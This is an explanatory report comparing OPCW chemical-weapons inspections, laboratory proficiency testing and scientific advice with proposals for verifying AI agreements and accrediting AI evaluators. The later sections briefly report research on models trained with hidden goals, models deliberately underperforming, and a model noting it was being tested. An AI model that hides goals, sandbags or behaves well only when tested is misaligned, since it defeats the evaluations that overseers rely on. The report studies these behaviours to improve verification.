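| Type of site | Inspections in 2024 | Sites open to inspection | Chance of a visit in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
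| Schedule 1 | 11 | 28 | 39% | 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 229 | 18% | 87% |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 374 | 2.7% | 24% |
| OCPF | 137 | 4,441 | 3.1% | 27% |

For OCPFs, the ten-year figure is 1 − (1 − 137/4,441)¹⁰. This formula assumes that selection is independent each year, but the program favours sites that inspectors have not seen for a while. If inspectors never returned to an OCPF, they would cover 1,370 in ten years, or 31 percent. The assumption matters more for Schedule 2, where strict rotation at 42 visits a year would reach all 229 sites within six years.

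In 2024, a Schedule 3 plant, which makes chemicals that armies have used as weapons or weapon ingredients, was slightly less likely to be inspected than a plant making unlisted chemicals. That is hard to justify by risk, though ten inspections is a small sample and the result could easily differ in another year.

These are the odds of a visit, but inspectors may miss something when they visit. Suppose that one OCPF does weapons work for ten years and that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing if they visit. The chance of exposure over the ten years is then about 14 percent. If ten plants did this, the chance that all of them would escape exposure is about 21 percent. A government planning a large programme spread over many declared factories would therefore run a serious risk of exposure, but one planning a single hidden workshop would not.

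Nobody has publicly reported a routine industry inspection that exposed a weapons programme. This may be because no government has run one in a factory it has declared. If so, the inspections have partly succeeded, since weapon makers have lost the use of thousands of ordinary plants. The inspections may also be too short to detect a programme. The inspection record alone cannot show which explanation is right. The UK government's guide describes the system modestly, as a way to build confidence and deter cheating.

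Syria has faced more demanding inspections than the routine kind. A special team of OPCW experts found the gaps in its declaration, and the Executive Council separately ordered inspections of two research centres twice a year, with sampling every time and access to every room. Routine teams have the same kind of equipment but use it in about one inspection in 35. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the two centres, in Barzah. Six years later, Syria had still not given an explanation that resolved the issue.

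### Fewer visits and missing money

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it recovered only to 160, 196 and 200 in the next three years. From 2020 to 2024, the OPCW made 487 fewer inspections than it would have at the old rate, or about two years' worth.

Part of the problem is that special missions, such as those in Syria, also take up inspectors' time. In 2024, industry inspections took 2,223 inspector days and special missions took another 820. An average OCPF visit takes a little over eight inspector days, so the special missions took as much time as almost 100 of these visits. The OPCW has saved some travel by sending one team to several sites in a single trip, which it did 54 times that year.

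In November 2025, the Conference adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025). It provided for 210 inspections in the first year and 241 in the second, according to *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (Indian delegation to the OPCW, 2025). The UK government welcomed the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025). If all the inspections added since 2024 went to OCPFs, a plant's chance of a visit would rise from 3 to 4 percent a year, and from 27 to 34 percent over ten years.

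The following March, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Rampling, was still calling for "restoring 241 industry inspections" in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Governments also disagree about how to use the visits. China had received 567 industry inspections by November 2026, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has asked members to reform the inspection system and "optimize" its arrangements.

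On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the year's €83 million budget was missing (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters). The United States, the largest contributor, had not paid its full share. The Russian state agency Sputnik put the arrears at about €20 million and quoted Dallafior as saying she had ordered a pause in operations from 1 December to review the plans for 2027 (*禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作*, 2026). The return to 241 inspections was therefore in doubt as the year ended. When a large contributor pays late, inspections can fall everywhere, including at its own factories and those of its rivals.

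### Staff who have to leave

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and its staff can normally serve for no more than seven years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from Uppsala University, blame this limit for a steady loss of expertise. Even if every inspector stayed the full seven years, the OPCW would have to train about 14 replacements a year. An inspector who joined at the start of 2020 had a third of the normal number of visits to learn from during two of those seven years.

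The limit keeps the staff from becoming a permanent bureaucracy, brings in people with recent experience of industry and spreads posts among more countries. But an inspector in the sixth year, who has seen perhaps a hundred factories, is probably much better than a newcomer at spotting an odd one, and that skill is hard to write into a manual. Inspectors who will soon need another job also have a reason not to offend the governments or chemical companies that might hire them.

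### The exceptions in American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, let the President refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. It also banned sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, a condition the Senate had already attached to its consent to the treaty in 1997, and it exempted low concentrations of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals from reporting and routine inspection.

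The treaty contains no such right of refusal. The UK government tells British companies that member states cannot refuse an inspection or sampling. The American sampling rule does less damage than it appears to, since most analysis takes place on site and the United States has its own OPCW-approved laboratories. But it matters in a serious dispute, when other governments would want a laboratory outside the country under suspicion to confirm the results.

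No president has publicly used the power to refuse an inspection. The main harm is the precedent, because any government that wants to keep inspectors out can now cite the law of one of the treaty's chief sponsors. The law also weakens American complaints about obstruction elsewhere. Defenders could answer that the Senate might never have approved the treaty without such assurances, and that a treaty with an American exception was better than one without the United States. That is a fair argument for passing the law in 1998, though it doesn't explain why Congress has kept the exceptions since.

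### What inspectors could check in a data centre

An inspector can learn a good deal by looking around a chemical plant, because its reactors, pipes and storage tanks limit what it can make. An inspector can learn much less by looking around a data centre, because the servers look the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The inspector would need to know what the chips have been computing.

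Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose six ways to find out. They concentrate on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. A verifier must confirm that declared work was what the developer claims and followed the rules, and also that there was no undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Each of the six methods could supply separate evidence:

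| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they compute, for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and a trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
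| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and intercepts | Adversarial, and hard for other states to check |

The last three could start soon because they need no new technology. The first three would give a developer less room to cheat, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers solve a list of engineering problems. So an early agreement would have to rely on people, as chemical inspections mostly do.

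The physical sensors come closest to a mass balance. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips that draws 140 megawatts when busy, counting cooling and everything else. Over 90 days at full load it would use about 302 gigawatt-hours. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier takes 33 days, so it would account for 111 of them. If the operator can show that customers' requests used another 152, then

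302 − 111 − 152 = 39 gigawatt-hours unexplained

That is enough to run the whole data centre for nearly 12 days and perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the EU's reporting threshold. An inspector would certainly want to ask about it. But chips draw different amounts of power for different tasks, which makes the estimate uncertain, and a 10 percent error over the whole period would be 30 gigawatt-hours. The method would therefore catch only large hidden runs.

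A verifier can also check a declared run by repeating part of it. The developer saves the state of the model at many points during training, the verifier picks some at random, and a trusted computer redoes the steps that follow to see whether it gets the same result. Repeating one-thousandth of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 chips a little over three days at the 35 percent efficiency assumed earlier. The check takes little compute, but the verifier's computer must handle the developer's code, data and model, which the developer most wants to protect.

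### Managed access for a model

A company can cover a machine with a sheet to hide it from inspectors, but an AI model is a file that a thief could copy in seconds. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes having software do the inspection instead of people. The technique, called confidential computing, runs a program inside a protected part of a chip so that nobody outside can read the data it is working on. Both sides can inspect the program beforehand, and only its answer comes out, whereas a human inspector could remember other things they saw.

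The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a version in which each side kept its own data private. The verifier needs privacy too, because a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

Harack suggests a stronger arrangement for rival states. While a developer trains a model, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that identify the data and computations without disclosing them. The developer hands over only these codes. Later it takes the original material to a data centre that both sides guard, where a computer confirms that the material matches the codes, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. A developer who substituted a harmless model at that stage would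 be caught, because the model would not match the codes.

Today's confidential computing would not be secure enough for this. The industry built it to protect commercial secrets, and Harack doubts that it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The codes also don't cover work done on chips that never produced codes, so the accounting for power and chips would still be necessary. Within those limits, the approach improves on managed access at chemical plants. When a company covers a machine, inspectors have to judge what is under the sheet, but a program could examine the whole model without anyone seeing it.

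The notice period would also need rethinking. In 120 hours, the imagined data centre could perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or its developer could delete the evidence of a year's work. Short notice would matter less if the verifier collected records continuously, because the developer could not alter them after being notified of an inspection.

### Who would inspect, and for what pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. International inspectors appeared in 47.4 percent of multilateral mechanisms and 4.9 percent of bilateral ones. Organisations with their own inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that work between visits.

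Those percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, so the contrast is large but rests on few cases. The database also records what negotiators agreed to, and a common arrangement may still be bad at catching cheats. The finding supports the practical point that nearly 200 states cannot all inspect one another. It is less useful for an agreement between the United States and China alone, because bilateral agreements have tended to rely on each side's own inspectors.

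The study, from a two-day research workshop in April 2026, recommends a new international body with three layers of checking. A monitoring network would continuously gather data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when the data looked strange, when a state asked, or routinely at the largest sites. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a short-notice inspection, so no government would need to accuse another.

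The automatic trigger is the most original part, because it removes the diplomatic repercussions that have discouraged states from demanding such inspections of chemical sites. It is also the riskiest, because it could produce too many false alarms. About 70 percent of the larger chemical transfers show a discrepancy, nearly always for innocent reasons. If ordinary changes in a data centre's workload set off alarms at a similar rate, inspectors would spend their time on harmless customers and governments would soon switch the trigger off. Inspectors could use routine visits during a trial period to measure the rate of false alarms before the trigger takes legal force.

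For AI monitoring, staffing could be harder than the technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 100 inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million, more than the OPCW's annual budget of about $91 million. A body that paid OPCW salaries would attract fewer experts and lose them sooner, particularly if it copied the OPCW's seven-year limit on tenure.

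The gap applies to only some jobs. Chemical inspectors can check invoices and meters without knowing how to invent a drug, and much of an AI inspector's work would likewise be accounting, hardware checks and interviews. The people who are expensive to hire are those who can judge whether a model is dangerous or whether a test was any good. Companies could lend these experts, but the experts would then be judging their past and future employers.

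### Outside access to AI developers today

Outsiders already examine some of AI companies' safety claims, but only with the companies' agreement. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the dangers of its own models.

METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for letting evaluators see more. Harack notes that developers usually give evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them question a model but not examine its training data or internal workings.

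Better access would only partly help, because even evaluators with full access to an AI model would need a test they could trust. A chemical inspector who completes a mass balance knows roughly how much material could have escaped notice. AI evaluators have no comparable figure, because there is no agreed way to measure how often a test for dangerous behaviour fails.

METR's review also lacked the legal backing of an OPCW inspection. METR could not demand entry or choose a different company to visit, and no law obliged Anthropic to answer its criticisms. But METR published its judgement, whereas an OPCW report on a factory stays confidential and governments judge its findings.

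*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would give government evaluators a right to be stationed inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it had one Republican backer at the time.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for resident inspectors. Under it, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left through its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Resident inspectors can check without notice, see ordinary working days and learn how a site normally operates. They may also grow friendly with the people they watch, so it would be wise to rotate them between companies.

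The Americans at Votkinsk reported to Washington, though, while the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be American officials watching American companies. Other governments would have to rely on those officials' findings, much as they rely on a National Authority's account of a chemical plant that OPCW inspectors have never visited.

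## Scientific advisers and the laboratories that test samples

Inspectors can check an invoice against a stock record on site, but they need outside help to find out what a suspicious sample contains and whether new science has made the treaty's lists and methods out of date. The OPCW relies on a network of national laboratories to analyse samples and on its Scientific Advisory Board for advice on scientific developments.

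### How the advisers work

Article VIII of the CWC requires the Director-General to set up the Scientific Advisory Board. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General picks 25 of them for three-year terms, renewable once. Governments cannot tell the scientists they nominate what to conclude. The full Board meets about once a year. When a subject needs more time or other skills, the Director-General can create a temporary working group of Board members and outside experts for a year or two.

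The Board reports to the Director-General, who replies in writing, and member states receive both documents. The process can be quick when the Director-General can act alone. According to the OPCW, the Board recommended a working group on AI at a session that ended on 31 May 2024, and the Director-General agreed on 4 July.

Governments can take many years to act on scientific advice. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a chemical that acts on the brain into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The next year the Board judged it unlikely that anyone would find a chemical of this kind with a sufficient margin of safety. Governments were still debating a draft decision on police use of such chemicals in 2019, according to the daily reports in the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). In December 2021 they voted that spraying these chemicals as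 an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The delay came from the treaty's wording. Negotiators had left the term "law enforcement" vague so that everyone could accept the text, and scientific advice could not settle what it meant.

The working groups have a better record on practical matters. According to *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a short history, the Board's advice helped shape the laboratories' analytical methods. A working group on education led to a permanent advisory board on that subject. The Biological Weapons Convention has no similar advisory body, although the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, has simulated one.

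### How a laboratory earns its place

In an OPCW proficiency test, one experienced laboratory prepares the samples by adding small amounts of relevant chemicals to ordinary material such as soil or water. Another marks the answers. The participants don't know which chemicals each sample contains, and some samples contain none. They have 15 days to identify the chemicals and document the evidence. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a chemical that is not there.

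To become a designated laboratory, a participant needs top marks in two of three successive tests and at least the next-best mark in the third. It must then take part every year, and it can lose its status after a poor result. Requiring a run of good results helps to separate skill from luck. A laboratory with a 60 percent chance of passing any one test would pass three in a row only about 22 percent of the time (0.6³), compared with about 86 percent for a laboratory with a 95 percent chance.

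At the end of 2024 the OPCW had 30 designated laboratories in 25 countries for environmental samples such as soil, and 18 in 14 countries for biomedical samples such as blood. By then it had run 55 environmental tests and nine biomedical ones. In 2019 neither Africa nor Latin America had a designated laboratory, and delegates from several countries wanted the OPCW's new technology centre to help change that. A government is more likely to trust a result if a laboratory in its own region helped produce it.

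Laboratories know when they are being tested, so they can assign their best staff and check everything twice. A pass therefore shows what a laboratory can do when it tries hard, which may be better than its ordinary work.

### Splitting samples between laboratories

The OPCW sends a sample from an investigation to at least two designated laboratories, which work separately. In September 2024, for example, Ukraine reported a toxic chemical near the front line in its Dnipropetrovsk region and asked for help. An OPCW team received a grenade shell and two soil samples that Ukraine had collected from a trench. The team checked the dates, places and equipment recorded in Ukraine's digital files and confirmed an unbroken record of who had held the samples. Two laboratories each found the tear gas CS. The results showed what was in the trench but not who had fired the grenade, and they depended on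 the custody records because OPCW staff had not collected the samples themselves.

Requiring two laboratories to agree makes false findings less likely, but it also makes a chemical that is present easier to miss. Suppose each laboratory has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a chemical and a 95 percent chance of finding it when it is present. If their errors are independent and the OPCW accepts a result only when both agree, the chance of a false finding falls to 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. The chance of detecting the chemical when it is present also falls, from 95 to about 90 percent. That is a sensible trade when a positive result may lead to an accusation against a government.

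The calculation fails if both laboratories make the same mistake for the same reason. A contaminated sample or an incorrect shared reference would mislead them both. Mass spectrometry, a common method, breaks molecules into fragments and measures their masses, producing a pattern that an analyst can compare with those of known chemicals. The OPCW keeps such patterns in its Central Analytical Database. At the end of 2024, the database held mass spectra for 4,711 chemicals, 64 more than four years earlier, but it held high-quality data from a newer technique for only two chemicals.

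Laboratories submit the measurements, and a Validation Group of specialists checks them. Its members need not work for a designated laboratory, but their National Authorities must nominate them. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-Seventh Meeting of the Validation Group* (2024) recommends deleting 55 duplicate infrared records from the database, as well as the records for one compound whose name and structure were wrong. The Executive Council, a body of diplomats, must approve deletions before they take effect. A laboratory can protect itself against a bad record by measuring a pure sample of the chemical alongside the unknown sample.

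The OPCW also routinely sends laboratories control samples, whose contents it knows, to check the quality of their work. One of these led to a political dispute in April 2018, after the poisoning in Salisbury, England, of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put an ingredient of that agent into a control sample, and that the Swiss laboratory had correctly found it. Outsiders could not check this because the full results were confidential.

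### What the advisers said about Novichoks

The poison used in Salisbury was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. No Novichok was on the treaty's schedules at the time, although people had publicly discussed the agents for more than 25 years.

In September 1992, weeks after negotiators finished drafting the CWC, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, wrote in a Moscow newspaper that a state institute had developed a new kind of nerve agent. Russia jailed Mirzayanov, who had worked at the institute, and dropped the case in 1994. He later moved to the United States and in 2008 published a book that described the agents in detail.

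In its report for the 2013 review conference, the Board mentioned a former Soviet scientist's publication on Novichoks and said that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed or what their properties were.

Some governments had more information than the Board. German newspapers and broadcasters reported in 2018 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s, sent it to Sweden for analysis and told several allies. In 2009 the US State Department instructed its diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's book, according to a cable that WikiLeaks published. The Board had no intelligence service and could not require these governments to share what they knew.

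There was a respectable reason for the silence, since the schedules are public and listing a family of nerve agents tells would-be poisoners which chemicals to look into. That argument was strong in 1992 but much weaker after 2008, when anyone could buy the book. Even in its limited position, the Board could have publicly asked for evidence, which would have forced governments to supply it or refuse.

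After the Salisbury poisoning, designated laboratories analysed samples that an OPCW team had collected. Within weeks, by 12 April 2018, they had confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, answering the question that the Board had been unable to answer. The Director-General then asked the Board for advice on new types of nerve agent, which it gave in July. But only a member state can propose a change to the schedules. If the Executive Council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it takes effect without a vote of the full membership. If a member objects, the matter goes to the Conference.

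In the CWC Coalition's account, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed adding five. Both proposals covered the Salisbury poison. The Council adopted the joint proposal on 14 January 2019 and voted down Russia's on 25 February, because many members doubted that its fifth family met the criteria. On 9 April Russia objected to the adoption and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to the Conference. Russia then revised its fifth family, and the United States and Britain reacted favourably. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, nearly 21 months after the poisoning. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

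Novichoks were illegal as weapons throughout the delay because the general purpose criterion already covered them. But until the change took effect in June 2020, no state had to declare work on them, and routine inspectors had no listed Novichok to look for. The laboratories' reference data took longer, and in April 2024 the Validation Group was approving nine records for chemicals in the classes that states had added in 2019.

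The case shows a weakness in the division of labour between advisers and states. Governments decide what evidence scientists assess and how to respond to their assessment. The arrangement failed when the governments with the best evidence preferred not to share it.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The Board noticed AI earlier than it did most new technologies. Its 2018 report for the treaty's review conference had a section on AI and related methods and recommended continued assessment. The Board held a two-day workshop in 2022 and repeated the recommendation in 2023. The working group began in January 2025 and ran for one year.

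The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, lists 15 members from 14 states, including people from universities and from the technology and chemical industries. The group met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the group's work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Members heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and agreed on their 16 recommendations by consensus.

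The group's main concern is that AI can replace some of the skill that has made chemical weapons hard to produce. Chemists learn through years of practice how to plan a process and correct it when it goes wrong, and this knowledge is difficult to get from a textbook. Software now helps with the planning. In a widely cited 2022 study, researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. To turn such a prediction into a weapon, somebody must still obtain materials, make the chemical and handle it safely. The group treats the study as a warning about falling barriers, and the study supports no stronger conclusion.

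Automated laboratories could affect inspections more directly. At a "cloud laboratory", a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots run the experiment, perhaps in another country. A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. It concluded that when customers combine remote laboratories with AI design tools, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may reveal only part of the activity. The customer may never buy or handle them. Better evidence might come from digital records, such as strange requests to a planning tool or attempts to hide a user's identity.

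Those records belong to software companies and laboratory operators, many of which don't have to file declarations. The group recommends that the Secretariat keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially those that don't check who their users are, and discuss the risks with them. It also wants a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. But it acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so a company could ignore the Secretariat's concerns unless its own government took an interest.

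The other recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. One is for software that converts declarations in several languages into searchable data, with an expert reviewing and approving every record. The software could also flag odd figures, including some that cause transfer discrepancies. However, Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, told the group that classified data limited the use of AI and that states did not agree on how to apply risk when choosing inspections, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). She also warned that better production methods might let someone make weapons in quantities too small to declare.

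Several recommendations, such as hiring data scientists and building training simulators, need money, and in November 2026 the OPCW was short of a quarter of its budget for the year. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), presenting the findings in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, emphasise that the group took a purely scientific view and that political considerations are for the Director-General and the states. Training for governments is moving faster than the other recommendations, partly because individual countries can pay for it. In 2026 a vice-minister at MIIT, China's industry ministry, spoke at the opening of a four-day course in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety, which had nearly 50 trainees from 31 countries.

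The project took 21 months from the Board's recommendation to the final report. The group concluded that no single assessment with a fixed end date could be sufficient, and it proposed continuous monitoring by the Secretariat, expert meetings or smaller Board groups. That is good advice for a treaty whose annex has changed once in more than two decades, though the slow step in the Novichok case came after the scientific assessment.

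### Scientific advice on AI itself

Two international groups now assess AI for governments. The first, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned by the governments that met in Britain in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but it makes no policy recommendations. Its editors issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow to keep up with AI.

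The second is a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026). The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The report documents scientific disagreement as well as consensus, whereas the OPCW's working group had to settle on findings that all its members could accept.

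| Body | Who chooses its members | Who receives its reports | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Director-General, from governments' nominees | Director-General, then member states | Director-General, in writing |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair picks the writers; governments nominate the advisory panel | Governments at AI summits | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's proposal | The UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nobody |

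The last column matters most. The Director-General can ignore the Board's advice but has to do so in writing, and the Council has had emerging technologies on the agenda of every regular session since July 2024. The two AI bodies report to meetings that can discuss their findings but cannot adopt binding rules. Defenders of keeping scientific advice separate from policy can argue that scientists who had to support a particular policy would soon face pressure from governments that dislike it. The American vote against the Panel's membership suggests that governments can apply such pressure even when there is no policy to oppose.

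Both AI bodies could also end up in the position the Board was in in 2012. They work mainly from published research, while companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not. If a company found a dangerous ability and kept it quiet, a panel could truthfully report that the evidence was insufficient. To be effective, a panel would need the right to ask companies and governments for unpublished results, and permission to publicly name those that refused.

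### Testing the evaluators

The nearest equivalents to designated laboratories in AI are government institutes and private evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, usually by agreement with the developer. METR, whose review of Anthropic's risk report the previous section described, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users, are independent organisations that do similar work. All four can publish respected results, but none had to pass an international examination first.

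AI evaluators could be tested much as the OPCW tests laboratories. In March 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment was close to an OPCW proficiency test, with the hidden goal in place of the chemical in a soil sample. It also suggests that an accreditation scheme should certify evaluators for a particular level of access, since even a skilled team may miss a problem when it can only ask questions.

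Britain's AI Security Institute published an exercise in December 2025 that included controls equivalent to blank samples. One team prepared some models that deliberately performed below their real ability and, as controls, others that were simply weaker. A second team could not reliably tell them apart. An accreditation body would find this result useful, because it would show that nobody yet deserved a certificate for that task.

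A test with controls can also set a pass mark that guessing will rarely reach. Suppose an evaluator receives ten models and must say whether each has a planted behaviour. Someone who tossed a coin for each would get at least eight right with a probability of

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 56 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5 percent

and would do so in three successive rounds about once in 6,100 attempts. If the organisers had to wait six months between rounds, as the OPCW roughly does, an evaluator would need at least a year to qualify, and the newest models would have changed by then. But models travel as files, so the organisers could hold a round every month. They would accredit a team's skill at finding problems and change the planted behaviours each time.

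Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that appear by accident, so finding them would be weaker evidence that an evaluator can find problems in real models. Chemical tests have the same limitation, since the organisers can add only chemicals that somebody has thought of. AI evaluation has a further problem, because a model, unlike a soil sample, may behave differently when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every accredited evaluator's tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being in a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit.

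### When two evaluators disagree

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models before their release in late 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Joint testing lets institutes share methods, but evaluators who use the same questions and software will probably make the same mistakes. The OPCW's repeat testing differs in that two laboratories work separately and compare answers at the end.

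Separate tests of AI can give different results without anyone making a mistake. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group that built the set, tested the released version the following April and measured about 10 percent. Unlike chemists who split a soil sample, the two groups had not tested the same thing. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems.

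Repeating tests on an AI model would therefore require a stricter definition of the sample. A cryptographic code could identify the exact model file, and the evaluators would have to agree on the model's instructions, the tools it could use, the computing power for each question and the number of attempts. If the developer changed any of these later, the old result would apply only to the old version. Each evaluator should choose its own questions, so that matching results are not just a product of using the same ones.

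The rule for combining their findings should also differ from the OPCW's. Suppose each evaluator has a 60 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability that is present, a 10 percent chance of reporting one that isn't, and errors independent of the other's:

| Rule for reporting a danger | Real danger found | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 60% | 10% |
| Both must find it | 36% | 1% |
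| Either may find it | 84% | 19% |

Requiring agreement suits an accusation of treaty-breaking, where a false alarm is very harmful. Delaying a release for two weeks of further tests is easier to reverse, so one evaluator's finding should be enough. The two rules can be used in sequence, so that a single finding leads to more tests and any penalty requires independent confirmation. A second evaluator would help less than the table shows, because today's methods tend to miss the same things.

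### A reference set that doesn't wear out

The OPCW can share its database of chemical spectra with every member because publishing a chemical's spectrum does not change the chemical. AI test questions lose their value once developers have seen them, since a model can learn the answers in training. Whoever maintains an international set of questions would have to keep it secret and replace it regularly.

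Its answers would also need review by a body like the Validation Group. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists. A later review organised by the exam's creators found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the biology, chemistry and health answers. Either rate would be unacceptable in a chemical database, and the difference between them suggests that reviewers' judgments on hard questions will also need checking.

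Reference models would last longer than reference questions. An international body could store fixed copies of several models, some clean and some with a known planted behaviour. Every accredited evaluator could test them alongside each new model, as chemists run control samples. If a stored model's score shifted, the evaluator's method must have changed. The body would still have to add new reference models as AI improved, because an evaluator who can find a planted behaviour in an old model may miss the same behaviour in a much more capable one.

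## When a state hides weapons

A government with weapons to hide can keep them away from the declared sites that routine inspectors visit. To address this, the CWC lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any place under another member's control. No member has demanded one in the 29 years since the treaty took effect. When Syria hid weapons, the OPCW investigated by other means, several of which it had to invent.

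### How a challenge inspection would run

A government that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons would normally start by asking about it. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to answer each other's questions about compliance within ten days. The government can also ask through the Executive Council, which may have experts examine an unconvincing answer. If doubts remain after 60 days, the government can request a special session of the Conference. It can also skip these steps and demand an inspection at once.

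The demand goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the type of site, the rule the state may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. The accuser can hold back the exact location until the Director-General has to pass it on to the accused state, at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if it considers the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least nine abstain or vote against stopping it. In an ordinary Council decision, by contrast, the side that wants action has to find the votes.

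The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the latest times for each step at an undeclared site:

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the boundary in the demand or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | The inspectors have reached the site |
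| 108 | The inspectors have access inside the boundary |

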